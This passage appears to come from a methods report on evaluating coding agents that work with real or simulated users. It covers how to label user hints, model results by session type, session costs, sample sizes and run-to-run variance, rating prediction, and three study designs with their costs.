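The comparison has two limits. Runs with the scripted user could last ten hours instead of six, which may have helped slower agents. More importantly, the scripted user mainly supplies information already in the full instructions, so the comparison can't measure how much a real user's own ideas would add.

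A third version, with only the opening request and no user, would show how much the user's answers help. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of tasks from the opening request alone, 50% with a user, and 65% with full instructions. The missing details lower the success rate by 35 percentage points, and the conversation recovers 20 of them.

### Labelling what the user contributed

A live session has no matching run without a user, but labeling the user's messages can show where the user helped. A new requirement describes what the user wants, a hint suggests how to do it, and a correction points out that the work is wrong. A codebook should allow several labels per message, because one message can do more than one of these. When the shop developer told the agent to use the scheduler the shop already had, she was both correcting it and giving it the solution.

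The labels let evaluators report the share of goals an agent met before any hint and the share it met afterwards. Suppose agents A and B both meet 80% of the goals, but A meets 70% without a hint and 10% after one, while B meets 40% without a hint and 40% after one. B would probably be much less useful to someone who doesn't know the answer. User Correction might not reveal this difference, because a friendly hint doesn't count as a correction.

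Hints can be hard to recognise. "Have you checked how many database calls it makes?" is a question, but it gives away the diagnosis. Labellers should check what information a message contains and whether the agent already had it.

Even a perfect label can't show what would have happened without the hint, since the agent might have found the idea itself a minute later. An evaluator can test this by rerunning the session repeatedly from the message just before the hint and leaving the hint out of half the runs. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time with the hint and 60% without it, the hint raises the success rate by 30 percentage points.

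### Results by type of session

Even when two models are compared fairly, the better one may depend on how the user works. Kim and colleagues grouped their 58 tasks in two ways, by whether any requests depended on events during the work and by how much detail the opening request gave. The table shows burden-adjusted success, multiplied by 100.

| Model | No event-dependent requests (35 tasks) | Some event-dependent requests (23 tasks) | Detailed opening (26 tasks) | Brief opening (32 tasks) |
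|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.4 | 85.0 | 70.5 | 90.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70.6 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 87.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 86.3 | 63.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76.9 | 63.7 | 74.5 | 69.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.2 | 63.0 | 64.3 | 67.7 |

GPT-6 Sol fell from first to fourth when requests depended on events. It fell less in the other grouping, from first with detailed openings to third with brief ones. Sol ranked first with detailed openings mostly because it needed fewer messages than the two Claude models, which both met slightly more goals (about 65% to Sol's 63.5%). With brief openings, the two Claude models met about 65% of the goals and Sol met 60.5%.

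The event-dependent tasks may also favour agents that work like the recorded one, because they are more likely to run the same test or review and so prompt the same request. Many of the recordings came from an early release of SWE-chat, in which Claude Code accounted for most sessions. That could have helped the Claude models, though Kimi K3 also met more of these goals than Sol did. With one run per task and small groups, the table is better evidence that the type of session matters than that a particular model suits a particular user.

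Evaluators can also describe users by their habits. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives its simulated user a numerical profile, such as 0.213 for vagueness, 0.261 for pushback and 0.404 for changing requirements. If evaluators measured real users in a similar way, they could report success separately for vague and precise users, or for those who often change their requirements.

How often a user objects depends on how well the agent works. If an evaluator groups sessions by how often the user objected, the group with the most objections will contain the agent's worst work, and demanding users will seem to get poor results. It is safer to measure a user's style from earlier sessions, preferably with other agents, or from the opening request.

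### Steering as part of the work

Lepine and colleagues object to removing the user's influence. They consider the two contributions inseparable and argue for evaluating the person and the model as a unit. In their test of this approach on a financial valuation task, people generally produced better work when they used more of the model's output. The benefit shrank when responses were incoherent, when the conversation covered too many subtasks, or when the information was too far from what the person already knew. The same response may therefore help one analyst and confuse another, so its value depends partly on the user.

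They are probably right that nobody can divide the credit for a session into exact shares. Even in the experiment with image models, where the researchers could rerun every request, the split depended on which change came first. But choosing a model doesn't require dividing the credit. In the earlier example, switching from X to Y raises success by 5 points with experts and by 10 with novices, and a randomised trial could measure both gains without determining how much the user contributed to any session.

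How an evaluator should treat steering therefore depends on the claim. For claims about what the model can do alone, hints and rescues inflate the score, so the evaluator should give the model full instructions or count only the goals it met without help. For claims about what people and the model achieve together, the evaluator should keep all the steering and choose users who resemble those who will do the work. A firm of mostly novices should expect 60% from model Y, however well experts do with it.

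An evaluation that makes a claim about user burden should measure the user's steering. One that makes a claim about how much AI adds also needs similar people to do similar work without AI. Steering, including the time it takes, then counts as part of working with AI. This comparison is the hardest to arrange, as METR found when developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

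## Cost and sample size

Random assignment, reruns without a hint and comparisons with unaided work all take extra sessions. Evaluators therefore need to know what each session costs and how many they need to tell a real difference between two models from chance.

### What a session costs

Paying people is usually the largest expense. For the Kolab recordings, Hayati and colleagues paid each professional $100 for two one-hour sessions, plus a bonus for extra time. That is $50 a session, or $5,000 for all 100 sessions before bonuses. METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first trial and $50 in its second. If the second trial's 800 tasks took two hours each, the lower rate saved $160,000. But it probably discouraged some developers from taking part, and METR is now considering shorter trials, possibly with higher pay.

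Model runs are cheaper, but an evaluation can need many of them. In SWE-Together, Wu and colleagues ran seven models twice on each of 109 tasks, for a total of 1,526 runs and about 650 hours of agent time, though many runs can happen at once. The agents produced between 30,000 and 74,000 output tokens per task and took between 11 and 39 minutes. At an illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, 74,000 tokens cost $1.85. The real bill is higher because the agent rereads its files and the conversation at every step. In Agent Arena, the median task with Claude Fable 5.2 cost $33.11.

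A simulated user adds at least one model call after every turn, and testing the simulator can take more runs than using it. Kim and colleagues ran 1,780 replays to test whether five versions of a simulated user reacted sensibly to a changed agent (89 tasks, two kinds of agent and two runs for each version). They needed only 290 to rank five models with the finished simulator.

Judging long sessions is expensive too. Hayati and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra predict satisfaction for only 276 of their 435 rated steps because of the cost. Building environments takes a lot of material. Wu and colleagues screened about 100 recordings for every task they kept, although the ones their fixed rules rejected cost almost nothing to screen. Storage needs can also limit what a benchmark covers. When Kim and colleagues built environments for newer sessions, they left out projects that needed a lot of disk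 space, such as those requiring Android's development tools.

Privacy review mostly takes staff time. Both Kolab and the study in which 16 people judged simulated versions of themselves needed approval from a university ethics board. For the simulation study, Kim and colleagues replaced passwords and identifying details on the participants' own computers, uploaded only the parts they needed and deleted them afterwards. This protects the participants but means the next team has to collect its own sessions.

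### Why a hundred tasks settle little

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample of all the tasks it could have included. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

With 109 tasks and a success rate near 60%, as in SWE-Together, the standard error of the success rate is about 4.7 percentage points. If two models are tested on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or 6.6 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 13 points. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5. With a margin of 13 points, it could truly be as much as 18 points ahead or 8 points behind.

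This calculation assumes one run per task and ignores that both models attempted the same tasks, so it overstates the uncertainty in SWE-Together's results. It is about right for a study in which different people bring different jobs to each model. Such a study would detect a true 5-point lead only about 12% of the time. When it did, it would overestimate the lead, because only a measured gap of 13 points or more would be significant.

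To detect a difference δ with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, each model needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ δ²

sessions. For 5 points and a success rate of 60%, that is about 1,500 sessions per model. At Kolab's rate of $50 a session, 3,000 sessions would cost $150,000. Detecting a 10-point difference takes a quarter as many sessions and costs about $38,000. These figures assume that sessions are independent and either succeed or fail, that nobody drops out, and that the model runs and the judging are free.

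Comparing more than two models also raises the chance of a false lead. Seven models make 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good and the 21 tests were independent, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false lead would be 66%. The tests share models, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting every pairwise comparison, including those that nobody plans to report.

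### The same tasks and repeated runs

Giving both models the same tasks helps because they tend to struggle with the same ones. Comparing them task by task removes the difficulty they share. Miller's formula for the number of tasks then becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A² ÷ *K* + σ_B² ÷ *K*) ÷ δ²,

where *K* is the number of runs per model on each task. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's results vary between identical runs, and ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from task to task.

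The SWE-Together results give rough values for these terms. A model's run-to-run variance is its pass@1 minus its pass², which is 0.11 for Opus 4.8 and 0.10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models' chances of success correlate at 0.5 across tasks, as in one of Miller's examples, ω² is about 0.13. Detecting a 5-point difference would then take the following numbers of tasks and runs.

| Runs per model on each task | Tasks | Total runs per model |
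|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| 2 | 750 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 550 | 2,750 |

Using the same tasks cuts the requirement from about 1,500 to 1,080. Repeating runs reduces the number of tasks further but increases the number of runs, so it pays only when tasks are expensive to build. With the values above, the cheapest number of runs per model is about

√(0.79 × cost of building a task ÷ cost of a run).

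If a task costs $60 to build and each run costs $10, two runs per task is the best choice. If the task costs $600 to build, the best choice is seven. At SWE-Together's yield, building even 550 tasks would require about 57,000 recorded sessions, five times as many as Wu and colleagues had.

With only 109 tasks, running each task twice would give a margin of error of about 9 points, and unlimited runs would only reduce it to 7. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which reruns can't change. It matters to a team that wants to know how the models will do on its next hundred jobs. If the claim is only about these 109 tasks, five runs of each would reduce the margin to about 4 points.

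Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation in scores that reruns can reduce. They ran 12 set-ups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 runs in total. Each set-up's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At the typical level of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

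Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make it always choose the most likely next token, did not remove the variation between runs. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. In a session with a user, such a difference can change what the user asks for next, so results may vary even more.

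The models in those runs were much weaker than today's best, but newer models also vary. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of 32 web applications, reports three full runs for several commercial models. Scores range from 0 to 1, and their standard deviation between runs was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. A team can't tell from one preliminary run how much its model's scores vary. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) instead uses 52 runs of each pairing on one task, which measures the variation on that task well but can't show how the agents would do on others.

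### Several sessions per person

Having each participant do several sessions saves on recruitment, but the sessions are not independent. In Kolab, how unevenly people spaced their interactions with the AI correlated at 0.59 between their first and second sessions. People who work similarly from one session to the next probably also succeed or fail somewhat consistently.

Suppose that two sessions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2 in whether they succeed, and that each person does ten. If everyone uses only one model, the number of sessions has to rise by a factor of

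1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8.

The number of sessions needed to detect a 5-point difference rises from 3,000 to 8,400, a factor of 2.8. If everyone instead does five sessions with each model, differences between people cancel out, and the factor falls to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, or 2,400 sessions. This assumes that the better model helps everyone equally and that habits formed with one model don't affect work with the other.

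Analysts who treat related sessions as independent will report margins of error that are too small. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, a published margin of 5 points should be between about 8 and 12.5 points.

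Running more sessions reduces only random error. As a test, Zhou and colleagues created a simulated user that favours one agent. Even 10,000 sessions with a simulated user like that would give a precise but wrong result.

### Ratings from 36,000 sessions

A company with its own product can avoid recruiting people. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2026, first released in October 2025), Chen, Malhotra and colleagues tested versions of the open-source coding agent OpenHands on more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. A program assigned each new conversation a version at random. The interface asked users for a rating from one to five stars after each piece of work, but they rated only about 5% of sessions, which left 1,747 rated sessions with an average of 4.07 stars.

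To use the unrated sessions as well, they trained a statistical model to predict the ratings from 15 features, such as the user's mood, the number of messages and whether the agent uploaded code. They then combined real and predicted ratings for each version of the agent:

estimate = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions).

The weight λ depends on how well the predictions match the real ratings. Suppose users give an average of 4.1 stars, and the model predicts an average of 4.0 for the rated sessions and 3.8 for the unrated ones. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 4.0) = 4.0. If the model always predicts half a star too low, the error cancels out because it lowers both predicted averages equally.

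Chen and colleagues report that this made their confidence intervals 39.5% narrower on average, with gains from 5.5% to 65% across four comparisons. Those gains look too large. On ratings it hadn't been trained on, their best model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the real ones. In theory, if there are plenty of unrated sessions, a correlation of *r* narrows an interval by

1 − √(1 − *r*²),

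which is about 4% here. A gain of 40% would require a correlation of 0.8. One possible explanation is that the model was predicting some of the ratings it had learned from, which would make it look more accurate than it was. Their simplest model, with a correlation of 0.24, narrowed the intervals by only 3% to 5.5%, close to what the theory predicts. It would be safer to plan on a gain of a few percent.

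Users' preferences for Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for an agent that showed its plan, were statistically significant only when the predicted ratings were included. The preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 was significant with the real ratings alone (a difference of 7.5%, with an interval from 1.3% to 13.6%).

The method also can't correct for who chooses to rate. It assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, but people who rated had sent more messages. If dissatisfied users tend to leave without rating, the average will be too high, especially for models where this happens more often. In the rated sessions, people sent about 30% fewer messages with GPT-5, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that users gave up earlier. But people also sent fewer messages when the agent showed its plan (13 on average, compared with 19), and they rated those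 sessions slightly higher.

Users' ratings often disagreed with benchmarks. Across seven types of task, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the matching benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven. The largest disagreement was over writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19 points on the benchmark but trailed by 17.9% in users' ratings. The samples for individual types of task are small, with as few as 35 ratings. The full comparisons, with 150 ratings per version, had margins of error of about 6 to 8 points, and with 35 ratings per model the margins would be about twice as wide. The overall preference for Claude is therefore much better supported than the results for most individual types of task.

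Even with volunteers, the models cost an average of $2.62 to $3.05 per conversation. At that rate, all 36,000 sessions would have cost about $100,000, or $58 for every rated session, slightly more than Kolab paid a professional for an hour. But most of that money would have been spent anyway, because the users were there to get work done.

### Three designs

The table uses rough prices. Building a task costs $60 (an hour of a programmer's time and some computing), and a replay costs $10, including the simulated user and the judge. A one-hour session costs $50 for the participant, $10 for the model if the session uses one, and $25 for an expert to check the deliverable. Planning, privacy review and analysis are extra. The last column gives the smallest difference in success rates that the design would detect 80% of the time, under the same assumptions as before.

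| Design | Sessions | Cost | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 tasks, two agents, two replays each; 16 people review replays of their own work | $6,000 | 19 points |
| Medium | 300 tasks, three agents, two replays each; 100 sessions with people per agent | $62,000 | 8 points in replays, 19 with people |
| Large | 4,500 people, one session each, with model A, model B or no AI | $370,000 | 5 points |

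The small design can support a claim that one agent is far better than another on the team's own kind of work, at least with this simulated user, but it can't rank two agents that are close. It is also good for finding common failures before paying for more sessions. The 16 people can point out unrealistic messages, but they are too few to establish how widespread an opinion is. In Kim and colleagues' study, 12 of 16 participants concluded that a cheaper model was good enough for their session, and the 95% interval for that proportion ran from about 48% to 93%.

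The medium design can rank agents on replayed work when their scores differ by 8 points or more. The sessions with people check the simulated user, though they would reveal only large errors. At SWE-Together's yield, producing 300 tasks takes roughly 31,000 recordings. A team without that many could write scripted tasks instead, but the ranking would then apply only to the situations the designers chose.

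The large design can show what people achieve with each model, how much effort it takes them, and how much each model helps compared with working without AI. Everyone would get an assigned job, because people who choose their own tend to leave out jobs they don't want to do without AI. The results would therefore apply to jobs like the assigned ones, not to work people would choose for themselves. They would also apply only to people willing to take part.
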